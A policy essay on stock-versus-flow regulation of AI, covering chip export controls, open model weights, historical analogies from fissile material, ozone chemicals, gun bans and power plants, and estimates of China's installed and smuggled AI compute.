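# Stocks and Flows in AI Regulation: New Chips and Training Runs versus What Already Exists

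## What stocks and flows are, and the three AI stocks

A stock is the amount of something that exists at a given moment, and a flow is the amount added or removed over a period. Most rules on artificial intelligence act on flows, imposing duties when somebody sells a chip, trains a large model or releases one. Rules of this kind leave the existing stock alone, as US export controls on AI chips show. In October 2023 the US government barred exports of Nvidia's H800 chip to China, after a year in which they had been legal. The policy analyst Gregory Allen testified to Congress that Chinese buyers took "an enormous number" of H800s and of a similar chip, the A800, in that year. Exact figures are not public, but Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over those twelve months came to more than $9 billion.

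The ban stopped further sales but did not stop buyers from using the chips they already had. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on H800s and published it in December 2024. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes the company's own figure of 2.788 million GPU hours for the training (GPUs are the type of chip in question), or about 2,000 chips running for 58 days. In mid-2025, some twenty months after the ban, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) described DeepSeek running V3 and its reasoning model R1 on clusters of H800s.

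Three people told Reuters that DeepSeek also had some H100s, a stronger chip that US rules never allowed into China, while Nvidia said its review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies* includes both accounts. DeepSeek reportedly used smuggled chips for a later model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Besides chip sales, US controls restrict the use of chips in very large supercomputers, a limit that the Chinese company Tencent very likely breached, according to Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. Still, the sales ban itself had no effect on an H800 that was already in a Chinese data center.

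### The arithmetic

One line connects the stock to the flow:

S(next year) = (1 − d) × S(now) + F

S is the stock. F is the number of units that arrive during the year. The retirement rate, d, is the share of the stock that fails or that owners take out of use each year. A complete and perfectly enforced sales ban sets F to zero but does not change S(now) or d.

Suppose a country buys 100,000 AI chips in one year and doubles its purchases every year, reaching 1.6 million in the fifth, and that no chip fails. After five years the country has 3.1 million chips, and 52% of them are less than a year old. The share would be about the same after ten years, because each year's purchases slightly exceed all earlier purchases combined.

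Then sales stop. If d is zero, the country keeps its 3.1 million chips for good. If d is 20% after that, the stock loses a fifth of what remains each year, so its half-life is about 3.1 years (0.8³·¹ ≈ 0.5).

| Years after sales stop | Stock, d = 0 | Stock, d = 20% | Stock if sales had kept doubling, d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.10 million | 3.10 million | 3.10 million |
| 1 | 3.10 million | 2.48 million | 5.68 million |
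| 3 | 3.10 million | 1.59 million | 21.6 million |
| 5 | 3.10 million | 1.02 million | 85.5 million |

The ban looks weak if the worry was what the country could do with the chips it already had, because about half of them still work three years later. It looks strong if the worry was how many chips the country was going to get, since it now has only 7% of what it would have had without the ban. Timing matters a great deal in both cases. If sales had stopped one year sooner, the stock would have been 1.5 million chips instead of 3.1 million, and the US government took a full year to close the H800 gap.

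The constant rate d is a simplification. *AI and Compute*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used a conventional lifespan of three years for AI chips in one calculation. If every chip in the example worked for exactly three years and then stopped working, 2.8 million would be in use when sales stopped, 2.4 million a year later, 1.6 million after two years and none after three. Most chips in a fast-growing stock are new, so under this assumption the stock shrinks slowly at first and then faster. Real chips probably behave somewhere between the two models.

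Proposals other than export bans can also leave existing chips untouched. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine a plan to build tamper-resistant monitoring hardware into new AI chips. They point out that even if every new data center chip had to include this hardware from some date on, large quantities of recent chips without it would remain, and their owners could use them to break the norms the hardware was meant to uphold.

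Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, described "stock and flow accounting" for computing power in *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, a short forum post of 5 October 2022. The post appeared two days before the first broad US controls on AI chips. Under this system, regulators would know in real time who possesses each individually numbered chip and would penalize undeclared transfers. The post was mostly a request for precedents, and the first suggestions included nuclear material, firearms and cars. The idea has continued to appear in later work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which O'Keefe co-wrote, discusses an international registry of AI chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) has a version that follows each chip from the factory to its destruction.

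O'Keefe also listed the traits of an ideal precedent, starting with the requirement that the tracked thing be a physical object. Chips meet this requirement, but the other two AI stocks don't, because they are files.

### Chips, weights and derivatives

An AI model today is a file containing a very large quantity of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets the weights, adjusting them to improve the model's predictions on enormous amounts of text, images or other data. For leading models, the first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less computation.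 Inference is running the model, which happens every time somebody asks a chatbot a question. A single training run needs vastly more computation than a single answer, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that inference takes up most AI computing because there are so many answers.

Hosting means running a model on a server for other people to use. In the strict sense, a hosted model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and has users send requests over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and change it.

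The three stocks are installed chips, published weights, and the derivatives people make by modifying those weights. Each accumulates differently, which affects what a rule on new additions can achieve.

Chips can be added together, since two thousand do roughly twice the work of one thousand. Analysts add up different models by converting them into H100-equivalents, units of the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Smuggling in chips equal to 1% of a country's stock adds 1% to the total. The sum is only approximate, because training a leading model has required chips in one place with very fast connections, and scattered chips are much less useful for this. That disadvantage may be shrinking. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that recent methods have made it more feasible to train large models on scattered hardware. As those methods improve, the sum becomes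 more accurate.

Published weights do not sum. What counts is mostly the most dangerous model that anyone can download. Suppose, to invent a scale, that the published models score 20, 35 and 40 for danger. Another model at 30 changes nothing, and so do a million more copies of the model at 40. One release at 60 moves the level to 60 for everybody, whatever all the other developers do. The stock equation therefore takes another form:

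M(next year) = the larger of M(now) and R

Here M is the level that published models have reached, R is the score of the most dangerous new release, and there is no d. The level can also climb in small steps. If each new release scores one point above the last, each increase looks minor, but after twenty releases the level has gone from 40 to 60. Bengio and colleagues likewise point out that acceptable increments of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, can compound into a large total.

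The maximum has to be taken separately for each kind of harm, because a model that is best at writing malware may be poor at biology. A weaker model that runs on a laptop may also matter more than a stronger one that needs a rack of servers. Extra copies of a file do not raise the level, but extra copies running at the same time can do more damage. The number that can run at once depends on chips, so it is already included in the first stock.

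Derivatives also add up by spreading a capability across purposes and users. Developers fine-tune open-weight models for minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. Others fine-tune them to remove the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, which takes "an afternoon" according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Coverage is a better measure of this spread than the number of derivatives. It is the range of purposes for which a working version exists and the range of people who can get one. The thousandth legal-drafting version adds almost nothing to coverage, while the first good version without refusals adds a lot, because people who can't fine-tune a model can then download it. Distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, can have a similar effect without access to the weights, so hosting a model instead of releasing its weights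 does not fully prevent its abilities from spreading.

Unlike chips, copied model files don't wear out. Platforms can delete a model from their sites, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that motivated people can still find copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere. By contrast, the developer of a hosted model can change it or switch it off for every user on the same day.

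Published model weights can last forever, but they may become less dangerous over time. Aarne and Petrie argue that whoever has the most computing power will have the most capable models, and can use them to build better defenses against older ones. If that is right, published weights have something like a retirement rate, which is the speed at which defenses make an old model harmless. That rate is much harder to measure than the failure rate of a chip, and it probably differs a lot between, say, software attacks and biological ones.

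### Event or condition

Flow rules impose duties when an event occurs, such as a sale, training run or release, while stock rules impose duties based on a continuing condition, such as possession, operation, hosting or use. Suppose that, from the day a rule takes effect, a company stops buying, training and releasing anything new but carries on with what it already has. It has no duties under a flow rule. It does under a stock rule, unless lawmakers have exempted whatever existed before the rule. This exemption, known as grandfathering, brings a stock rule close to a flow rule in practice.

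A single law can contain both kinds of rule. Executive Order 14110, in effect in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), which is a flow rule. It also required companies to report the "acquisition, development, or possession" of very large computing clusters. The possession requirement is a stock rule because possession is a condition. The kind of rule depends on what triggers the duty, not on how long the duty lasts. Under the EU's AI Act, training with more than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk. The resulting duties can last for years, but a training run triggers them, so this is a flow rule. Compute thresholds generally work this way. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's threshold, the American one and a non-statutory British code, and found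 that none of them attaches any obligation to inference.

Some rules target use. In May 2025 the US agency in charge of export controls warned companies about the risks of using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, as Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) explains. The warning gave companies that already had Ascend chips reason to worry even if they bought no more.

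Rented chips are harder to classify. Some AI developers mainly use capacity rented from other companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If a cloud company rents a chip it installed in 2023 to a new customer today, a rule triggered only by chip sales does not apply, because nobody has sold or shipped the chip. A regulator could cover the rental with either a flow rule or a stock rule. A requirement to check who each customer is before signing a contract is a flow rule, because each new contract triggers it. The flow is computing time, even though the chip is old. If the company must never let certain customers use its chips, that is a stock rule, because the duty holds every day, including for customers who signed years ago. Executive Order 14110 called for checks on foreign customers who rented enough computing power for a very large training run. Sastry and colleagues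 trace the idea to earlier proposals for closing a possible loophole in the October 2022 chip controls, which covered the sale of chips but not their rental.

When a company downloads an open-weight model from 2024 and starts offering it to the public this year, nobody has trained anything or published new weights, so training thresholds and release rules do not apply. The level of danger that published weights have reached also stays the same, but access grows because people who could never have set the model up themselves can now use it through a web page. A duty to notify a regulator before opening a new service would be a flow rule, triggered by the opening. A duty on everyone who hosts the model to watch for misuse would be a stock rule, and it would apply equally to this company and to one that has hosted the model since 2024. Neither duty would reach someone who copies the file onto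 a home computer and tells no one, because although copying is also an event, no regulator can see it.

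## When controlling the flow is enough, and what older regimes show

There is a decent argument for regulating new sales and releases and leaving the existing stock alone. It rests on four premises.

Controlling the flow is easier partly because sales and releases are easy to see. A chip comes with an invoice and often a customs declaration, and a developer who publishes a model has to tell people about it so that they can download it. To learn what is happening to a chip sold three years ago, a regulator has to track it down. A handful of companies also design most of the world's AI chips, and a regulator can deal with them much more easily than with every data center.

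A rule on future sales also does not take anyone's property, whereas a government that bans possession usually has to pay the owners or fight them. Australia bought back about 650,000 guns after it banned many semi-automatic rifles and shotguns in 1996. Stavins's *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2005) adds that many people think it unfair to change the rules midway, and that building pollution controls into a new plant often costs less than fitting them to an old one.

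For AI, the premise about growth probably matters most. Suppose a rule requires a safety feature on every chip sold from today. In the earlier example, where purchases double every year and a fifth of the chips retire each year, chips from before the rule make up 44% of the stock after one year, 7% after three and 1% after five. If purchases only replaced the chips that retired, the share after three years would be 51%, or 94% if 2% of chips retired each year instead of 20%. Growth helps less with bans than with rules that attach conditions to new items, because a complete ban stops the growth and new items never outweigh the old ones.

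The argument can fail in four ways. The stock may decay too slowly to wait for it to disappear. It may already be large enough to do the harm, so that additions hardly matter. Users may switch from new items to old ones once a rule makes the new ones more expensive or less useful. And people who see the rule coming may stock up first. Slow decay alone does little damage, since a few dozen old machine guns in museums are no great problem even if they last a century. It becomes serious when the stock is also large or users can easily go back to it.

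### Fissile material

Fissile material, one of the precedents O'Keefe listed, here means highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, which can sustain a nuclear explosion. The world had about 1,240 metric tons of the uranium and 570 of the plutonium at the start of 2025, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by IPFM, an independent expert panel. About 1,100 tons of the uranium and 140 tons of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so 140 tons would be enough for about 17,500 bombs. The main isotope in weapons plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years.

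For more than thirty years, governments have discussed a treaty to stop the production of fissile material for weapons. In 1994 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva that decides by consensus, asked the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find out what its members wanted. Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt insisted that the mandate explicitly include existing stockpiles, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995). India and the five nuclear-weapon states recognized under the Non-Proliferation Treaty replied that the UN resolution everyone had accepted covered only future production.

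The mandate in *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (1995) is to negotiate a verifiable ban on "the production of fissile material". Shannon got agreement by leaving open whether the ban would also cover existing material. Under the report, any delegation may raise past production, or the management of existing material, once talks begin.

*Taking stock of the fissile material cut-off treaty process* (Podvig, 2024) gives the arguments for and against banning only future production. Supporters argue that such a ban would limit the growth of arsenals, could bring production plants under control even in countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would be easier to negotiate. Separate agreements could cut stocks later. Critics reply that countries without nuclear weapons would have no leverage over those cuts, as has happened under the Non-Proliferation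 Treaty. A cut-off would also preserve existing inequalities. Russia has about 88 tons of plutonium in weapons or available for them and the United States 38.4, while China has about 3 and Pakistan less than one. These differences probably explain some of the disagreement in 1995, though not India's position, since India also has less than a ton.

Podvig suggests two intermediate options. A treaty could require countries to declare what they hold, or create a process for destroying whatever they volunteer as excess. Volunteering has worked on a large scale. After the Cold War, Russia converted about 500 tons of highly enriched uranium from weapons into reactor fuel, and the United States eliminated or converted about 163 tons of its own. But promises about stocks have proved easy to abandon. In a 2010 agreement, Russia and the United States each promised to dispose of 34 tons of plutonium.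 Russia suspended its part in 2016 and formally withdrew in October 2025, as IPFM reports, five months after the United States ended its own disposal program. France has said it will use material from dismantled weapons to make new ones if necessary.

The cut-off treaty has made almost no progress. Pakistan, with China's backing, has blocked discussion of it on procedural grounds every year since 2000, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. NPT Briefing Book's *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026) shows that the 2025 session held informal meetings on "areas of possible convergence" for possible future work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference also ended without an agreed outcome in May 2026, for the third time in a row, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes. The cut-off treaty's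 three lost decades can be blamed on either the demand to include stocks or the refusal to include them, so supporters of flow rules and supporters of stock rules can both cite this history.

The case for a flow rule is much stronger for AI chips than for plutonium. Only a few countries still produce fissile material for weapons, and they add little to an enormous stock that hardly decays, while the stock of chips is young, grows fast and wears out. Model weights differ from fissile material because they can be copied. A ton of plutonium can be in only one place, which makes accounting possible, and uranium that Russia has blended down is no longer in a bomb. But nobody could show that every copy of a published model had been deleted.

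### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of flow controls working. It limits countries' production and imports of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Worldwide production of CFCs, the best-known group, was due to end in 2010, and the ozone layer is recovering. There were few producers, and substitutes existed or soon appeared.

Chemicals already inside air conditioners, fire extinguishers and insulating foams, which specialists call "banks", keep leaking after production stops. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, complains in *Recovery and Destruction of ODS Banks* that the treaty does not cover chemicals that have reached the market. A 2020 paper by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, quoted by Cooling Post, says that "continuing emissions from remaining banks are not prohibited." The paper estimated that the CFC banks, if nobody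 recovers them, could add the equivalent of 9 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide and delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years.

Later refrigerants, which harm the ozone layer less or not at all but still warm the climate, have banks too. The Protocol's technical panel estimates that managing refrigerants properly throughout their life could avoid emissions equivalent to 39 billion tons of carbon dioxide between 2025 and 2050, as cited in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Maximising the Montreal Protocol's Potential for Urgent Global Climate Action*. That is about one year of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, though part of the savings would come from equipment not yet built.

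Banks also make the production ban harder to police. Emissions of the chemical CFC-11 rose around 2013, and scientists eventually traced most of the increase to eastern China. To be confident that somebody was making new CFC-11, they needed to know how much was leaking from old foam. Lickley (2022) gives this as a reason for estimating the banks carefully, and extends a statistical model of banks and their emissions to ten chemicals. Likewise, if nobody knows how many chips a country has, it is hard to tell a smuggled batch from the old stock.

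Governments have started to add stock measures to the treaty. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition describes a workshop for countries that are making inventories of their banks, including Ghana. TEAP (2026), the technical panel's latest report, covers the worldwide distribution of halon, a fire-fighting chemical. Halon banks are harmful but also useful, because aircraft fire systems still depend on recycled halon. An old stock can make a production ban easier to accept by supplying users who have no substitute yet.

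Each ton of CFCs in a bank does its damage once, when it leaks, while chips and models can do harm repeatedly. More importantly, once CFC production had really stopped, the banks could only shrink. A published model can spread to any number of new computers after its developer has stopped releasing anything, because making another copy costs almost nothing.

### Assault weapons

The 1994 US assault weapons ban restricted only the flow of new guns and magazines, because Congress grandfathered everything made before 13 September 1994. Without that exemption it would have been a stock rule, since it covered the "manufacture, transfer, and possession" of certain semi-automatic guns with military-style features, and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. In *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, an evaluation for the Justice Department, Koper, Woods and Roth (2004) estimated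 that the exempted stock included more than 1.5 million assault weapons and about 25 million large magazines.

The stock of magazines grew after the ban began. The exemption depended on the date of manufacture, so dealers could keep importing old magazines, and they brought in another 4.7 million between 1995 and 2000, adding nearly a fifth to the exempted total. To win votes, legislators had also dropped a requirement to register later sales of the exempted guns, so there was no record of where those guns went.

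People also stocked up on assault weapons before the 1994 ban. Prices rose by more than 50% during the congressional debate, as dealers and collectors bet that the guns would become valuable, and manufacturers made more than twice their average output of the previous five years. The extra guns were apparently enough to meet demand for years, since prices had fallen most of the way back by early 1996. Debate about a future ban gives people who may want the item later a reason to buy it now, and gives producers a reason to make as many as they can before the deadline. If sales double in the year before a rule begins, the stock on the day it begins is as large as if sales had stayed normal and the rule had begun a year later. Chip buyers facing export controls have had the same incentive to buy early.

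The results were mixed. The share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72% across the six cities in the study. Most of the decline came from assault pistols, whose makers cut output by 80% within about three years. Assault rifles showed no clear decline, partly because manufacturers removed a flash hider or a bayonet mount and sold nearly the same gun legally. Congress had dropped a clause that would have covered close substitutes. Criminals used other guns with large magazines as often as before or more often, at least through the late 1990s. Koper and colleagues think the enormous exempted stock is the likely reason.

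That failure mattered more than the success because, by most estimates, assault weapons figured in only about 2% of gun crimes before the ban, and guns with large magazines in 14% to 26%. The evaluation could not credit the ban with any of the fall in gun violence, and predicted that the effects of renewing it would be "small at best". It also warned that the exemption had made any effect gradual, so ten years might be too short a test. The ban expired on 13 September 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*.

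Some evidence favors flow rules even for durable goods such as guns. In a federal analysis of 17 cities, guns less than three years old made up between 22% and 54% of those that police seized, depending on the age of the person who had them. If much of the harm comes from recently sold items, a rule on sales can work long before the old stock is gone.

Koper and colleagues expected the ban to work mainly through price. As the exempted guns became scarce, they would become more expensive, and criminals would be less willing to pay for them. Chips could follow this pattern, and they wear out sooner than guns. But model files never become scarce. One person who downloads a model the day before a rule takes effect can supply everyone who didn't, so the price stays at zero however strict the rule on new releases is.

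### Old power plants

Guns and CFCs stayed in use because they already existed. Exempting old things from new rules can also make people keep them longer. In the 1970 Clean Air Act, Congress left existing power plants out of its strictest standards because many seemed close to the end of an estimated 30-year life, according to ExchangeMonitor. The exemption also had a political use, since grandfathering helps "to buy the support of existing sources", as the law professor Richard Revesz wrote in Environmental Law Reporter (2016). Stavins adds that established firms often like strict standards for new plants because they keep competitors out.

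Stavins calls rules that are stricter for newer things vintage-differentiated regulation, and he explains how they affect old equipment. An owner keeps a machine until the yearly cost of maintaining it reaches the yearly revenue it brings in. Competition pushes that revenue down until a new machine only just pays for itself. If a rule makes new machines more expensive, firms buy fewer of them, the price of what the machines produce rises, and old machines become worth keeping for longer.

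Suppose, for example, that maintenance costs nothing at first and rises by $10 a year, and that there is no interest. Owners scrap a machine when maintenance costs as much as the machine earns, so a machine that lasts T years earns $10T a year. Over its life it earns $10T² and needs $5T² of maintenance, which leaves $5T² to cover the purchase price. At a price of $500, the machine lasts 10 years. If a rule on new machines raises the price to $720, revenue rises to $120 a year, and owners of exempt machines keep them for 12 years.

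Real markets seem to behave this way, although the harm varies. One study that Stavins reviews found that US environmental rules raised the average age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, mostly without a significant effect on emissions. Another found that utilities ran old plants harder because new ones had the added cost of equipment to remove sulfur. An economist estimated that the 1981 car standards cut new-car sales by 2% to 5% over five years and raised carbon monoxide emissions by about 1% for the first four, but that by 1990 emissions were 4.5% lower than they would have been without the standards. Exempting older cars only delayed the benefit, perhaps because cars wear out fairly quickly.

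Stavins expects the problem to be worst where equipment lasts a long time and new versions are much cleaner than old ones. His remedy is a limit on total emissions with tradable permits, which treats plants of all ages alike. This is a stock rule because the duty comes from operating a plant.

Unlike old power plants, which are dirtier than new ones, old AI models are usually weaker than new ones and so usually less dangerous. Regulators may therefore be content if a rule on new models leads some users to stay with old ones. The worry about prolonging the use of old equipment applies better to chips. If new chips had to contain the monitoring hardware that Aarne and Petrie examined, owners of older chips would have an extra reason to keep them running. Model files have no maintenance cost, so in the example above nobody would ever scrap one. An exemption for published models in an AI law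 therefore cannot make the files last longer, but it does relieve the companies that host them of duties they would otherwise have.

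## How much AI computing power is installed and how fast it ages

The earlier example assumed that purchases double every year, but the world's stock of AI chips grows faster than that. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, three times the total of a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. New chips take weeks or months to install, so the computing power in operation was lower, equal to about 16 million H100s if installation took one quarter and 12 million if it took two.

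Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. (The 4.6 in the title is for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips.) At 2.6-fold growth, the total would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, which looks plausible because Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million this year. Figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) imply about 44 million in July, more than this growth rate would give by then, so the current total is uncertain by perhaps a third. Growth in the capacity added each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

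If a stock of chips grows by a factor g each year and none retire, chips less than a year old make up 1 − 1/g of it. For g = 2.6, 62% of the stock is less than a year old and 85% is less than two years old. If a fraction d of chips retires each year, the share under a year old is 1 − (1 − d)/g, which is 69% for g = 2.6 and d = 20%. The totals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* include retired chips, on the grounds that fast growth makes them a small part of the whole. A 20% annual retirement rate would lower the total by only about 11%.

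These numbers are a reason to regulate new chips, because a condition attached to every chip sold from today would cover 62% of the world's stock after one year and 94% after three.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. A regulator with authority over these five American companies could reach most of the stock. This gives some support to regulating existing chips, because one argument for regulating sales was that a few companies design most AI chips while the chips themselves are scattered. Use is fairly concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading AI developers totaling about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, and two of the five, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all of theirs.

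According to Bogaart and colleagues' newsletter, about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Export controls are meant to limit China's share, which is much harder to count.

### China's chips by source

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up the computing power Chinese companies had obtained through every channel by the end of 2025.

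| Source | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips abroad, used over the internet | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague who worked backward from what China's models would need for training and use also arrived at about 2.8 million. Excluding the chips abroad, the total inside China is about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's stock.

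China's legal chip imports changed with the export controls. Chinese buyers obtained about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, equal to only 62,000 H100s because the A100 is an older chip. In the following year, while the A800 and H800 were still legal, they bought another 155,000 H100-equivalents, a third of all the computing power that China has legally imported. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the tighter rules, adding 224,000 H100-equivalents.

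The H20 figure probably understates what the chips can do, because Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both convert chips by peak arithmetic speed alone. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, and ChinaTalk's analyst thinks it is arguably better than the H100 for inference. The same method overstates Huawei's Ascend 910C. ChinaTalk counts it as 77% of an H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs about 60% as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

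Huawei's 910C accounts for more than half of the row for Chinese designers, and many of these chips are only partly Chinese. Epoch AI reports that a teardown found processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. US rules bar TSMC from making such chips for Huawei, so Huawei used proxies. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, says Huawei secured thousands of advanced wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) through the Chinese firms Bitmain and Sophgo. It considered this volume small compared with the number of older 910B chips that Huawei's Chinese manufacturer produced. But the 910C came later and is more powerful, so the chips obtained through proxies probably matter more than that comparison suggests. Nobody seems to have published reliable figures for how many were made abroad and how many in China.

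### Estimating what was smuggled

The most thorough study of chip smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It estimates the total both from chips leaving the legal supply chain and from chips reaching buyers in China, since every smuggled chip must do both.

The diversion figures come from allegations in indictments and news investigations covering 2024 and 2025. The allegations involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s in computing power, and two cases make up nearly 90% of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centers.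 Most of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

The researchers therefore discounted the allegations, then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. Their median assumption was that about a quarter of diverted chips had been detected. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

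For its resale-based estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 vendors in 2024 and the New York Times nearly 100. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit on sales for April to July 2025, when the H20 was banned and, according to the Financial Times, more than $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips changed hands. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

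The combined estimate comes from repeatedly drawing a random value from each distribution and averaging the two, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, most of China's computing power would be smuggled.

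The combined range is narrower than either of the two that went into it, and somewhat narrower than it should be. Averaging two independent guesses cancels out some of their errors, but these guesses are not fully independent because several of the same cases appear in both. Averaging also raises the median, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because both distributions have long upper tails.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate. A median of 530,000 H100-equivalents at a rate of about 25% means that the model treats roughly 130,000, less than half of what has been alleged, as both detected and delivered. With that number held fixed, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, about 220,000 at 60% and about 160,000 at 80%. The study gives the 90% range for the rate as 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The median rate is based on research into tax evasion,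 where authorities catch about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they catch 33%. The argument for a fairly high rate is that one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. That seems right, but two cases make up almost all of the evidence, so discovering one more on the scale of Supermicro would change the estimate a lot.

This has already happened to ChinaTalk's estimate, whose median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro indictment became public. The 2024 figure in its total comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

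| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, total | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

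The middle column does not sum exactly because ChinaTalk counted each chip smuggled in 2024 as one H100, while the 103,000 figure is adjusted for the weaker A100s among them. The remaining gap comes mostly from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 models, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s or more.

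These three studies are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk's simulation and the resale half of Epoch AI's both follow the CNAS method. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole gap consisted of AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through one country. That makes the lowest totals hard to believe but is little help in judging the highest.

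Smuggling also seems to grow with sales. By the study's median estimates, it tripled between 2024 and 2025 while the world's new computing power grew 2.7-fold, so smugglers took between 3% and 4% of new supply in both years. Two years are too few to establish a trend, and the H20 ban raised demand for smuggled chips in 2025. But if the share stays constant, smuggling will grow as fast as supply even if enforcement gets no worse.

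### Buying ahead of the ban

Companies can get around an export ban by stockpiling chips before it starts, which is usually legal, unlike smuggling them afterward. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, had a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the US government banned their export in October 2022. In 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that it had used A100s for preparatory experiments on its R1 model.

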